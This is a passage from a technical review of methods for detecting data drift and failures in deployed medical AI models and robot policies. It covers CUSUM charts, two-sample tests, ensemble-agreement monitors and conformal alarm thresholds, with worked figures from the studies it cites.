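The AUROC measured only how well the network recognised the 14 findings, which did not include Covid-19. That had barely changed, so tracking the AUROC had not failed, and by that measure the shift was benign. But the network had no category for the new disease, and a doctor could have mistaken the absence of the 14 findings for a healthy chest. An alarm about the inputs could have prompted someone to check whether the network still covered the right diseases.

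Averaging can also hide real changes in performance. When Kore and colleagues shifted the mix of patients towards one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, changed more for some individual findings. Tracking each finding separately therefore detects more of these changes, but the results are noisy and staff have many more charts to read.

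A hospital that regularly checks a model against confirmed diagnoses can still miss a decline in accuracy if the sample it checks no longer resembles its patients. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of patients are men. They will measure an error rate of about 11%. If 90% of patients are later women, the true rate rises to 19%, but a sample with the old mix will still give about 11%. Kore and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs partly because it can reveal that the sample needs changing.

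### How many cases a detector needs

In a second series of experiments, Kore and colleagues replaced between 5% and 50% of a set of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients, then compared the set with 4,000 reference images. The combined detector picked up the change when 5% of the images were replaced with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% for patients aged 65 and over.

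Those percentages exaggerate the difference. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the data with young adults raised their share to about 11%. The oldest group made up 62%, and replacing 30% raised its share to about 73%. The detector still needed a larger change among older patients, 11 percentage points against 5, and Kore and colleagues do not know why. The rarity of young adults can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors picked up an increase in inpatients, the largest class, more easily than an increase in outpatients. A hospital using such a detector could be slower to learn of changes that affect some groups of patients.

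Sample size mattered just as much. With a sample of 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 when the team replaced 40% of the images with images of men. If half the patients were men to begin with, that replacement would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology service may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one might need months.

Kore and colleagues did not correct their 5% threshold for repeated testing, so a hospital that copied the rolling comparison could expect a false alarm eventually. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) measured this problem on income data, using five common detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring cycles. Dividing the permitted error rate among the tests substantially reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

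Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied drift in which no single image looks unusual. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from Californian hospitals and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In each simulated shift, all the new images came from one subgroup of the original patients, such as women. Checking images one by one cannot detect such a shift, because every image could have come from the original data.

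The best detector tested was a classifier trained to distinguish new images from old ones. If it can tell them apart on images it has not seen before, the new and old images must have different distributions. The table gives the share of shifts it detected after training on 1,000 images.

| Images in the test sample | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
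| Only images of merely adequate quality | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Only women | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%, so the detection rates in the bottom row are no better than chance. With 30,000 training images, the classifier detected the shift to women 79% of the time. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which may explain why this shift was so much harder to detect. The shift to images too poor to interpret was the easiest to detect, and 100 training images and about 50 test images from each period were enough.

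### CUSUM on unusual images

Guan and colleagues distinguish drift from an anomaly, which is a single input far outside the training data. Removing the image may be enough to deal with one anomaly. If anomalies become more frequent, that is also drift, and a CUSUM chart can add up the evidence from day to day.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, built such a chart at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A neural network turns each image into a list of features. The monitor then calculates the cosine similarity between that list and the average list for the training images. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if the image is unusual. If $x_i$ is the average similarity on day $i$, the chart for a decline follows

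$$S_i = \min(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 + k),$$

with an alarm when $S_i$ falls below $-h$. Here $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The limit $h$ is often four standard deviations. A second sum detects increases. The chart needs no labels and no exact description of the drift, but a decline smaller than $k$ will not build up steadily.

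Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one experiment, the expected images were horizontal CT slices of the abdomen. Slices from other angles made up at most 1% of images for the first 30 days and 3–5% after that. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A simpler chart, which raises an alarm if a day's average is more than three standard deviations from normal, raised one on day 34, but most later days were within its limits. In another experiment, other kinds of images, such as bone X-rays, made up 2–4% of a stream of chest X-rays, and the CUSUM chart raised an alarm on the first day of the change.

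Children's chest X-rays were harder to recognise among those of adults. Checking each image separately gave a sensitivity of 0.854 and a specificity of 0.851. On a normal day with 100 adults, this check would flag about 15 images. If four of the 100 patients were children, it would flag three of them and 14 adults, raising the daily total to only about 18. The CUSUM chart detected the change within a day, but it had also raised false alarms before the change. One simulated month is too short to estimate how often false alarms would occur in use.

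Sensitivity depended heavily on the choice of features. For the CT slices, it was 0.014 with an autoencoder's features and about 0.98 with features from networks trained to separate the two kinds of slice. Hospitals rarely have labelled examples of a drift they haven't met yet, so for the chest X-rays the team trained a network without any, using only the distinction between healthy and abnormal chests. Its features still gave a sensitivity of 0.984 for images of other kinds.

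Zamzmi and colleagues warn against naming the cause of an alarm too quickly. The children's X-rays came from a separate dataset, so a different hospital or equipment may have contributed to the alarm, as well as the patients' ages.

### Shifts in hospital records

Hospital records can drift because staff change what they measure. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, their model used 91 items, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect drift, they applied an MMD test to the model's outputs, a combination they chose after trying several on artificial changes, such as added noise.

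They then applied the detector to real changes. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, had changed, and the detector found a shift in both cases. Comparing the whole pandemic with earlier years showed no shift, probably because the long period diluted a brief change. A rolling 14-day window did show a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

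Because the records included outcomes, Subasri and colleagues could check for harm. For patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12 after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing. For those with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the change in BNP testing. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many false alarms accompany each correctly predicted death, fell by 0.26. Whether that shift was harmful depends on which measure matters more to the hospital. Comparing only the model's outputs, as the detector did, could not show whether the shift was harmful.

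The team also simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. At a 5% threshold, the roughly 550 daily tests would produce about 27 false alarms on average even if nothing changed. These would tend to cluster, because each test covers a 14-day window that shares 13 days with the one before. When alarms triggered retraining, a stricter 1% threshold worked best, with 1,000 hospital stays per test and the previous 60 days as training data.

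Subasri and colleagues found that these updates worked better than updates at fixed intervals or no updates at all. The size of the benefit is doubtful, though its direction is more credible. They report a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over the unaltered model, which is possible only if that model had an AUROC of 0.56 or less, close to guessing. But they also report that the unaltered model had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020 in the diagnostic groups they describe.

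### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for cases on which equally plausible models disagree. Models that all fit the training data well will mostly give the same answer for familiar patients, but they may diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the training data can leave more than one answer open. A shift towards patients on whom the models agree should therefore cause no alarm, even if a two-sample test would easily detect it.

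*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* applies this idea in a monitor called D3M. D3M needs no training data once it is running, which helps a hospital that bought its model and can't access the developer's records. Experiments on images and healthcare data supported the approach, but its detection rate varies between runs, so an operator has to search through more settings before using it.

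Disagreement among the models means that the training data do not determine the answer for a case. But models trained on an old definition of a disease can all agree on a wrong answer, so these monitors, like other label-free ones, can miss concept drift.

### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used disagreement to check individual scans. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model tracks a commercial, FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The hospital can see the product's answer but not its internal calculations, so the Stanford team built five networks (sub-models) with different architectures and trained them on 18,370 labelled scans from a public dataset.

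For each new scan, the product first reports whether there is a bleed. The five sub-models then read the same scan independently, and each gives its own yes or no. The monitor counts how many of them agree with the product, from none (0%) to all five (100%), and converts the count into one of three confidence levels:

| Sub-models that agree | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
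| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

These levels are relative to the product's usual accuracy. The team set the boundaries by measuring the product's accuracy at each level of agreement and asking radiologists for their judgement. If confidence is decreased, the radiologist sets the product's answer aside and reads the scan conventionally. When only two sub-models agree with the product, the radiologist gets a warning if the product reported a bleed, but not if it reported no bleed.

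The team tested the monitor on 2,919 other scans, 45% of which contained a bleed.

| | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five sub-models agree | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was right on 91% of scans with full agreement and 65% of the others, so agreement helps predict whether the product is right. Fang and colleagues stress that full agreement on a wrong answer occurred in only 4% of scans. But those 138 scans are 23% of the product's 592 errors, and on each one the radiologist would have seen increased confidence.

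Most of these errors were missed bleeds. The study's counts imply that the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and that all five sub-models also missed 117 of those. If the five sub-models each missed 40% of bleeds independently, all five would miss the same one only about 1% of the time. They all missed 22% of the bleeds that the product missed, because very small bleeds are hard for every network to detect. Shared training data could make such shared misses more common, but Fang and colleagues do not know whether the product's developer used the same public dataset.

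The benefit of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to represent different settings and assumed that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about. When the product reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy was much larger than the rate of false alarms, which they define as warnings about answers that were in fact correct. When it reported no bleed, the comparison was less favourable:

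| Share of scans with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about negative results are not worthwhile at the lower rates. This gives an unnecessary second look the same weight as a missed bleed. In the bottom row, for every 1,000 negative results, the warnings would lead radiologists to make roughly 14 unnecessary checks and find four missed bleeds. Many hospitals would probably accept that, provided radiologists did not start to ignore the warnings.

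Building such a monitor for another disease requires a large labelled dataset. In the first paper, the benefit of more training data began to level off at about 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), puts that point at about a quarter of the dataset, or some 4,600 scans. The brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

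The experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect drift, because it pooled the scans instead of following them through time. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement by day, week or month, and treating a change in its distribution as a possible sign of declining performance. The policy brief describes the approach as a way to identify declining performance in real time, which the experiment did not demonstrate.

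A calculation from the published counts shows that such tracking could miss drift. Suppose bleeds fall from 30% of scans to 5%, while scans with and without bleeds look the same as before. The share of the product's positive reports that are correct would drop from about 87% to 46%. But the share of all scans with full agreement would barely change, from 55.0% to 54.3%, because full agreement is about as common on scans without bleeds as on scans with them. Among only the scans on which the product reported a bleed, full agreement would fall from about 75% to 56%. To detect drift, the hospital would therefore have to choose the right statistic, a reference period and an alarm threshold, none of which it needs for checking a single scan.

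### Clean drift and harmless drift

Injected drift is usually simpler than drift in a working hospital. In the simulations by Zamzmi and colleagues, the drift began on a known day after a month in which almost nothing else changed. In a hospital, patient numbers vary with the seasons, and several things can change at once, as when Covid-19 brought a new disease and kept other patients away in the same month. Repeated scans of one patient also resemble each other, but Zamzmi and colleagues had to treat CT slices as separate cases because their dataset did not identify patients. Detection delays in such experiments are therefore likely to be shorter than in practice. Koch and colleagues recommend testing their detectors on past drift from a device in use before relying on them.

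A real shift can also be harmless. The shift towards women was the hardest for Koch and colleagues to detect, requiring 30,000 training images. Their model's sensitivity was 0.66 both for women and for all patients, so the alarm would have been statistically correct but clinically unimportant. For patients with other conditions, sensitivity was higher than for everyone else (0.82 against 0.58) but accuracy was lower (0.90 against 0.94), so a shift towards them had a mixed effect. Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so a shift towards the group with the lowest figure could lead to many more missed cases. The detector's alarm would be the same in each case. Koch and colleagues propose that the manufacturer investigate the cause and likely consequences of a shift before deciding whether to change anything.

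## Experiments on robot policies

Researchers have used the outcomes of robot tasks, which are known quickly, to build and test failure monitors. These monitors work within a single attempt, where a warning after ten seconds can give the robot time to stop or ask for help. Drift, however, can be seen only over many attempts.

An operator might link the two time scales by using the share of attempts that trigger a warning as a proxy for drift. A rise from 5% to 15% over a month would be a reason to investigate, provided the failure monitor still works as well as it did when it was new. Experiments published in 2026 show that the monitor's performance may decline.

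### What a moved camera does to a policy

*LIBERO-MAX* tests policies that control simulated robot arms in pairs of runs. In the first run, the policy attempts a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, without interruption. In the second, the simulator replays the same actions until the gripper comes near its target, then makes one lasting change to the scene. Because the two runs are identical until then, a difference in outcome can be attributed to the change. The team ran 14 policies on 8,000 such pairs.

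Every policy did worse after the changes, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but only because it had succeeded in just 26.1% of the undisturbed runs. It failed 56.1% of the cases it had previously solved, while MolmoAct2, which started at 80.3%, failed 20.8% of its own. The type of change also mattered:

| Change during the task | Range of losses across 14 policies, percentage points |
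|---|---|
| Target or destination moves | 21.2–52.4 |
| Camera shifts or image noise begins | 13.3–49.7 |
| Lighting, colours or clutter change | 1.2–16.2 |
| An obstacle appears | 1.8–8.3 |

The X-VLA policy lost 43.0 points under camera and noise changes but only 1.2 under changes in lighting, colours and clutter. A detector that compares new images with old ones would probably react to both kinds of change.

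If somebody knocks a camera out of place overnight, it is already out of place when the next attempt begins. The team therefore also moved the camera before the task, using the same 1,000 cases for three policies:

| Policy | Success, original camera | Camera moved during the task | Camera moved before the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% |

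All three policies did worse when the camera moved before the task began than when it moved mid-task, because a policy that starts with the usual view can make some progress before the change. X-VLA often couldn't approach the target from the new view. The last column is the better guide to drift, so a test that changes the scene only mid-task can underestimate the harm.

An operator would notice X-VLA's collapse almost at once, because at its old success rate, five failures in a row would happen only about 0.3% of the time. But to have an 80% chance of detecting HiMem-WAM's 3.7-point fall with a standard test at the 5% significance level, the operator would need roughly 2,400 attempts before the change and as many after it.

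Giving the policies fresh images more often did not eliminate the drop in success after a change. In all 18 combinations of policy and interval between images, success stayed 11.1 to 23.0 points below the undisturbed level. Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Automatic checks confirmed that the altered scenes were physically valid, but nobody has shown that a robot could still complete every task.

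### Inconsistent plans and a judge of progress

Many current policies plan in short chunks. A policy might receive the latest camera images, plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight and plan again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel, a monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), uses this overlap.

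Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the procedure. These policies are random, so the same images can lead to many different plans. At each planning step the monitor draws a batch of plans and measures how far the overlapping part is from the previous batch, for instance with the MMD. It then adds up the distances since the start of the attempt:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat D_i.$$

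When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two plans can differ widely even though both are good. Comparing batches of plans avoids mistaking this difference for a problem. If half the plans go left at one step and half still do at the next, the batches match and the score barely rises. The score rises quickly when the whole mix of plans keeps changing, which tends to produce jerky movements and collisions.

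A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans, and so does one that stalls. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, the consistency score detected only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore has a second part, a vision-language model such as GPT-4o, which receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making adequate progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough for a stalled robot. Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does. Together the two parts detected 93% of the failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

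One of Agia's experiments tests whether monitors can distinguish harmful change from mere novelty. Two simulated arms had to close a box whose dimensions lay outside the training data, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three monitors that compared image features with those from earlier successes raised a false alarm in every successful attempt. The consistency score, using the MMD, raised false alarms in 7% of the successful attempts and detected 99% of the failures.

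On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and doesn't aim to predict them.

### Internal activations and unfamiliar inputs

The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) is designed for vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. It uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes while turning images into movements. In a plot of one VLA's activations on ten tasks, those from failing attempts clustered in the same region regardless of the task. In one run, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

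To build the monitor, the team runs the policy on several tasks and labels each attempt as a success or a failure. It then trains a small network, called a probe, to turn the policy's activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1. In one version, the failure score is the running total of these numbers. The labels apply to whole attempts, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

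Robot failures are hard to collect, and they vary. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show a single policy failing in half a dozen ways to put a square on a peg, from dropping it early to leaving it tilted. Their method, FAIL-Detect, needs data only from successful runs and treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign. Two of the several scores they compare performed well enough that later teams used them as standards.

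Random network distillation (RND) uses data from successful runs to train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The two networks' outputs tend to diverge on unfamiliar data, so the gap between them is the score. The other score, logpZO, uses a network trained to transform familiar observations into standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations usually land far from the centre of that noise, so the score is the squared distance from the centre.

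Policies can often cope with brief unfamiliar situations. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), therefore adds up the RND score over a sliding window, so that brief unfamiliar situations count for less than lasting ones. It combines this sum with a measure of how uncertain the planned actions are.

Monitors based on unfamiliarity have trouble with robots that often get new tasks. The *SAFE* team compared AUROCs on tasks used to train the monitors and on tasks held back, averaging over four combinations of policy and simulator:

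| Signal | AUROC, training tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations (SAFE) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The performance of Sentinel's consistency score varied greatly between policies. On new tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.85 for one policy and 0.48, no better than guessing, for another. An operator therefore can't assume from a monitor's published average that it will suit a different policy.

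### How conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. Most of the teams use conformal calibration, which relies on ranks much as the conformal martingales for drift do. The procedure needs a set of successful attempts that did not help to train the monitor. In the version that *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues use, the threshold changes during the attempt:

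$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful attempts at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. This allows for scores that normally rise as an attempt goes on.

A simplified case with a constant margin shows where the guarantee comes from. An engineer records the largest rise of the score above the average curve in each of 99 successful attempts, then sets the margin so that only four of those rises exceed it. If a new successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its largest rise is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 attempts. The chance that it triggers a false alarm at any point during the attempt is therefore at most 5%.

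This argument requires at least nine successes for a 10% limit and at least 19 for a 5% limit. Agia calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on ten successes, so the lowest rate the argument can guarantee for it is one in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee also covers only successful attempts. It does not limit the number of missed failures, and as with diagnostic tests, many alarms can be false when failures are rare. If 5% of attempts fail, and the monitor detects 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of successful attempts, fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

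Drift undermines the assumption that a new attempt takes place under the same conditions as the calibration attempts. If the lighting dims, for example, successful attempts may score higher than any in the calibration set and trigger alarms far more than 5% of the time. Failures may instead score lower, causing the monitor to miss them.

### Calibrating on deliberate changes

One response is to include altered conditions from the start, as Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do in *SAFECAST*, an extension of SAFE. They add distracting objects to a scene or reword the instruction without changing the task, for example from "pick up" to "lift". They then run the unchanged policy again and label the outcomes. They use these extra attempts to train the probe, set its threshold, or both.

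The table compares SAFE with the full method on attempts under conditions that differ from the original ones. F1 again combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with failed attempts as the positive cases. The last two columns give the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms.

| Test | F1, always predict failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
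|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every row. Rajaprakash and colleagues traced the curve only over a chosen range of alarm settings, so a rule that always predicts failure gets an area of 0 instead of the ordinary AUROC of 0.5. Readers can use these areas to compare the two methods, but not to compare them with monitors in other studies.

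On the real robot with π0, about 58% of attempts failed, and always predicting failure gave a higher F1 than either monitor. F1 is a poor guide when failures are this common, because it can favor a rule that stops every attempt and so prevents the robot from doing any work.

The largest gain in area, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the other three gains were. These tests compared 30 random seeds, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with new robot attempts. The experiments used few attempts, and the calibration data for π0 contained 14 successes under the original conditions and nine under altered ones.

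The monitors generally did worse when the team added changes in lighting, table colour and grammar to the original two kinds of change. Rajaprakash and colleagues also say that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee and may fail under changes that nobody anticipated. Wear on a gripper pad after months of use, for example, is harder to include in advance than dim light.

### When the failure monitor drifts

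*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested how a failure monitor is affected when the policy or its task changes. The data were 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms controlled by four VLAs. For each test, the researchers fitted a monitor on ten attempts at one task, used five more to set its threshold, and then switched to another task or another version of the policy without giving the monitor any signal of the change. Nearly every task had its own fine-tuned policy, so the switch usually changed both the task and the network that produced the activations.

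The experiments measured AUROC within each task, using each attempt's peak score up to the length of the task's shortest attempt. Without that cutoff, a monitor that tracked only elapsed time could appear to work well, because failing robots tend to continue until time runs out. On one simulated set of tasks, elapsed time alone would have identified every failure with about 10% false alarms.

| Policy | Attempts | Frozen monitor, before the switch | Frozen monitor, after | Updated monitor, after |
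|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct2 | 90 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.666 |
| Average | 434 in all | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.656 |

The frozen monitor's performance fell almost to chance. SAFE's probe, which the team trained on the same attempts, also fell, from 0.68 to about 0.55, so the problem was not limited to one design. Performance did not fall for π0, so the later improvement was a gain over a mediocre monitor rather than a recovery.

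The monitor can be subject to what is called concept drift in diagnostic models. It uses the policy's activations to predict whether an attempt will fail. After engineers fine-tune the policy again, the same activations may no longer indicate the same outcome.

Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this. When failing and successful attempts have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that stops 10% of the successes also catches 10% of the failures. Lowering the threshold to catch 80% of the failures also stops 80% of the successes. In the London mammography deployment, a new decision threshold removed many of the excess recalls because the model still ranked images well. Here the scores did not rank failing attempts above successful ones, and a new threshold doesn't change the ranking.

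### Refitting the last layer

Jadhav and colleagues use the outcome of each attempt to correct the ranking. Their monitor is a small network that condenses the policy's activations into a list of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the failure score. After deployment, only the 130 weights in this final layer change.

Let $z_c$ be the list of numbers at planning step $c$, and let $y_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. After attempt $e$, the monitor chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

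$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\left(y_k-\theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + a\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2+\delta\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared gap between scores and outcomes. Dividing by $n_k$, the number of planning steps in the attempt, keeps long failures from counting more than short successes. The discount $\rho$ makes older attempts count less, though at the chosen value of 0.999 an attempt still counts 94% as much after 60 more attempts. The term with $a$ pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$, and the last term, with a very small $\delta$, keeps the calculation stable.

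The effect of $a$ is easiest to see in a toy monitor with one weight and an input that is always 1. Without the discount and the last term, the best weight is

$$\theta = \frac{\text{number of failures} + a\bar\theta}{\text{number of attempts} + a}.$$

With $a = 10$, an original weight of 0.2 and six failures in the first ten attempts, the new weight is $(6+2)/20 = 0.4$, halfway between the old weight and the new failure rate. After 100 attempts, the old weight would have little effect on the new one.

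The monitor can solve the full problem exactly, without storing past attempts. On one core of a small robot computer, it took about 2 milliseconds per planning step and 1 megabyte of memory.

On the recorded attempts, the updated and frozen monitors both scored 0.53 in the first ten after a switch. By attempts 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. The updated monitor averaged 0.656 over all attempts after the switch, so it ranked a failure above a success about two times in three, which is useful but far from reliable. Jadhav and colleagues had fixed the comparison in advance for three of the four policies, but the pooled figure is exploratory.

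An operator normally knows when a robot gets a new task and could train a new monitor then. Such a monitor, given the exact time of the switch, averaged 0.613. The fair measure of the method's benefit in that situation is therefore its lead of about 0.04 over this monitor, rather than its 0.12 lead over the frozen one.

Updating also makes the monitor perform worse when nothing changes. Before the switch, the updated monitor averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one. The refit mostly added noise because it used so few outcomes from a task the monitor had already learned. Flipping a fifth of the outcome labels also lowered the AUROC on the real recordings by 0.036, and removing half of the labels lowered it by 0.060.

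### Why the threshold moves only after successes

The updated monitor still needs an alarm threshold $\tau$, and this adjusts by a separate rule. After each successful attempt,

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,(A - 0.1),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm, which is the target.

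The rule moves the threshold only after successful attempts because an alarm during a failing attempt is correct. If the threshold also moved after failures, the rule would push the alarm rate toward 10% of all attempts. If the policy then started to fail 40% of the time, correct alarms would raise the threshold until the monitor missed most failures. In a simulation, the monitor detected 94% of failures with 8% false alarms when the threshold moved only after successes, and 29% with 0.5% false alarms when it moved after every attempt.

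After $N$ successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within $21/N$ of the target. That is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100, which is too loose to be of much use. The guarantee also applies to the whole period rather than to each new condition. When the simulator changed the lighting and the objects together, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

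### The simulated tests

Jadhav and colleagues also ran the policy SmolVLA in simulation under dimmer light, recoloured objects, a camera moved by a few centimetres, and wear such as slippery gripper fingers. Conditions changed every 60 attempts. After designing the method on one set of tasks, they locked its settings and tested it on five others:

| Test | Frozen monitor | Updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
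| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| Seven other kinds of disturbance | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Original tasks, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Original tasks, policy fine-tuned by the team | 0.663 | 0.656 |

The last row is the exception. Its difference of −0.008 has a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.010, so updating may have done slight harm or none. The tasks were the same as in the row above, which suggests that the policy explains the different result, though Jadhav and colleagues do not establish why. None of the other monitors in their main comparison beat the frozen one in this setting either.

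Retraining the monitor whenever a detector found drift did worse than leaving it unchanged in all five tests. The detector used an MMD test, and retraining refitted the whole monitor on recent attempts. On the tasks used for design, the alarm came a median of 17 attempts late, and retraining discarded what the monitor had learned from earlier conditions. This left too little data to work with, even when the detector was right about the drift.

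A simple measure of unfamiliarity, which needs no outcomes, beat the updated monitor on the kitchen goals (0.805 against 0.748) but did worse than even the frozen monitor on the long tasks (0.663 against 0.707). An operator would have to test both on the policy in question before relying on either.

### Alarms that did not stop a robot

None of these studies used a monitor's alarms to stop or redirect a robot over months of service. Jadhav and colleagues fed recorded images back through each policy to recreate its activations. This is a fair test of a monitor that only observes, since observing doesn't change what the robot does next, but it can't show whether stopping the robot would have prevented damage. They count an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the task would have ended, so the robot may already have broken something before an "early" alarm.

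The recordings also could not give a realistic false-alarm rate, because five calibration attempts are too few for a 10% target. The team therefore set the target at 50% on the real data and reported only how well the monitor ranked attempts. The simulated changes were sudden, whereas gripper pads wear down gradually.

Acting on alarms would also change the data the monitor learns from. If a robot is stopped, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, much as treatment can hide whether a patient would have become ill. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping half of the attempts at their first alarm and withholding those outcomes from the refit. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.02, but they did not withhold any outcomes from the data used to set the threshold.

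The threshold rule would not work if every alarm stopped the robot. The threshold rises only after an attempt triggers an alarm and then succeeds, which could never happen. It would still fall by 0.005 after each success without an alarm, so the monitor would stop the robot more and more often. To prevent this, an operator would have to let some attempts continue after an alarm, with a person ready to take over.

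## Clinical models followed after deployment

Researchers who follow a model for months or years can't choose when its data change or make only one thing change at a time. Some observe a model that staff are using. Others run a frozen model silently alongside ordinary care, or apply it afterwards to stored records. The silent and retrospective designs can't show how staff would react to the model, but they avoid the problem that treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the predicted illness.

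### Overprediction as outcomes become rarer

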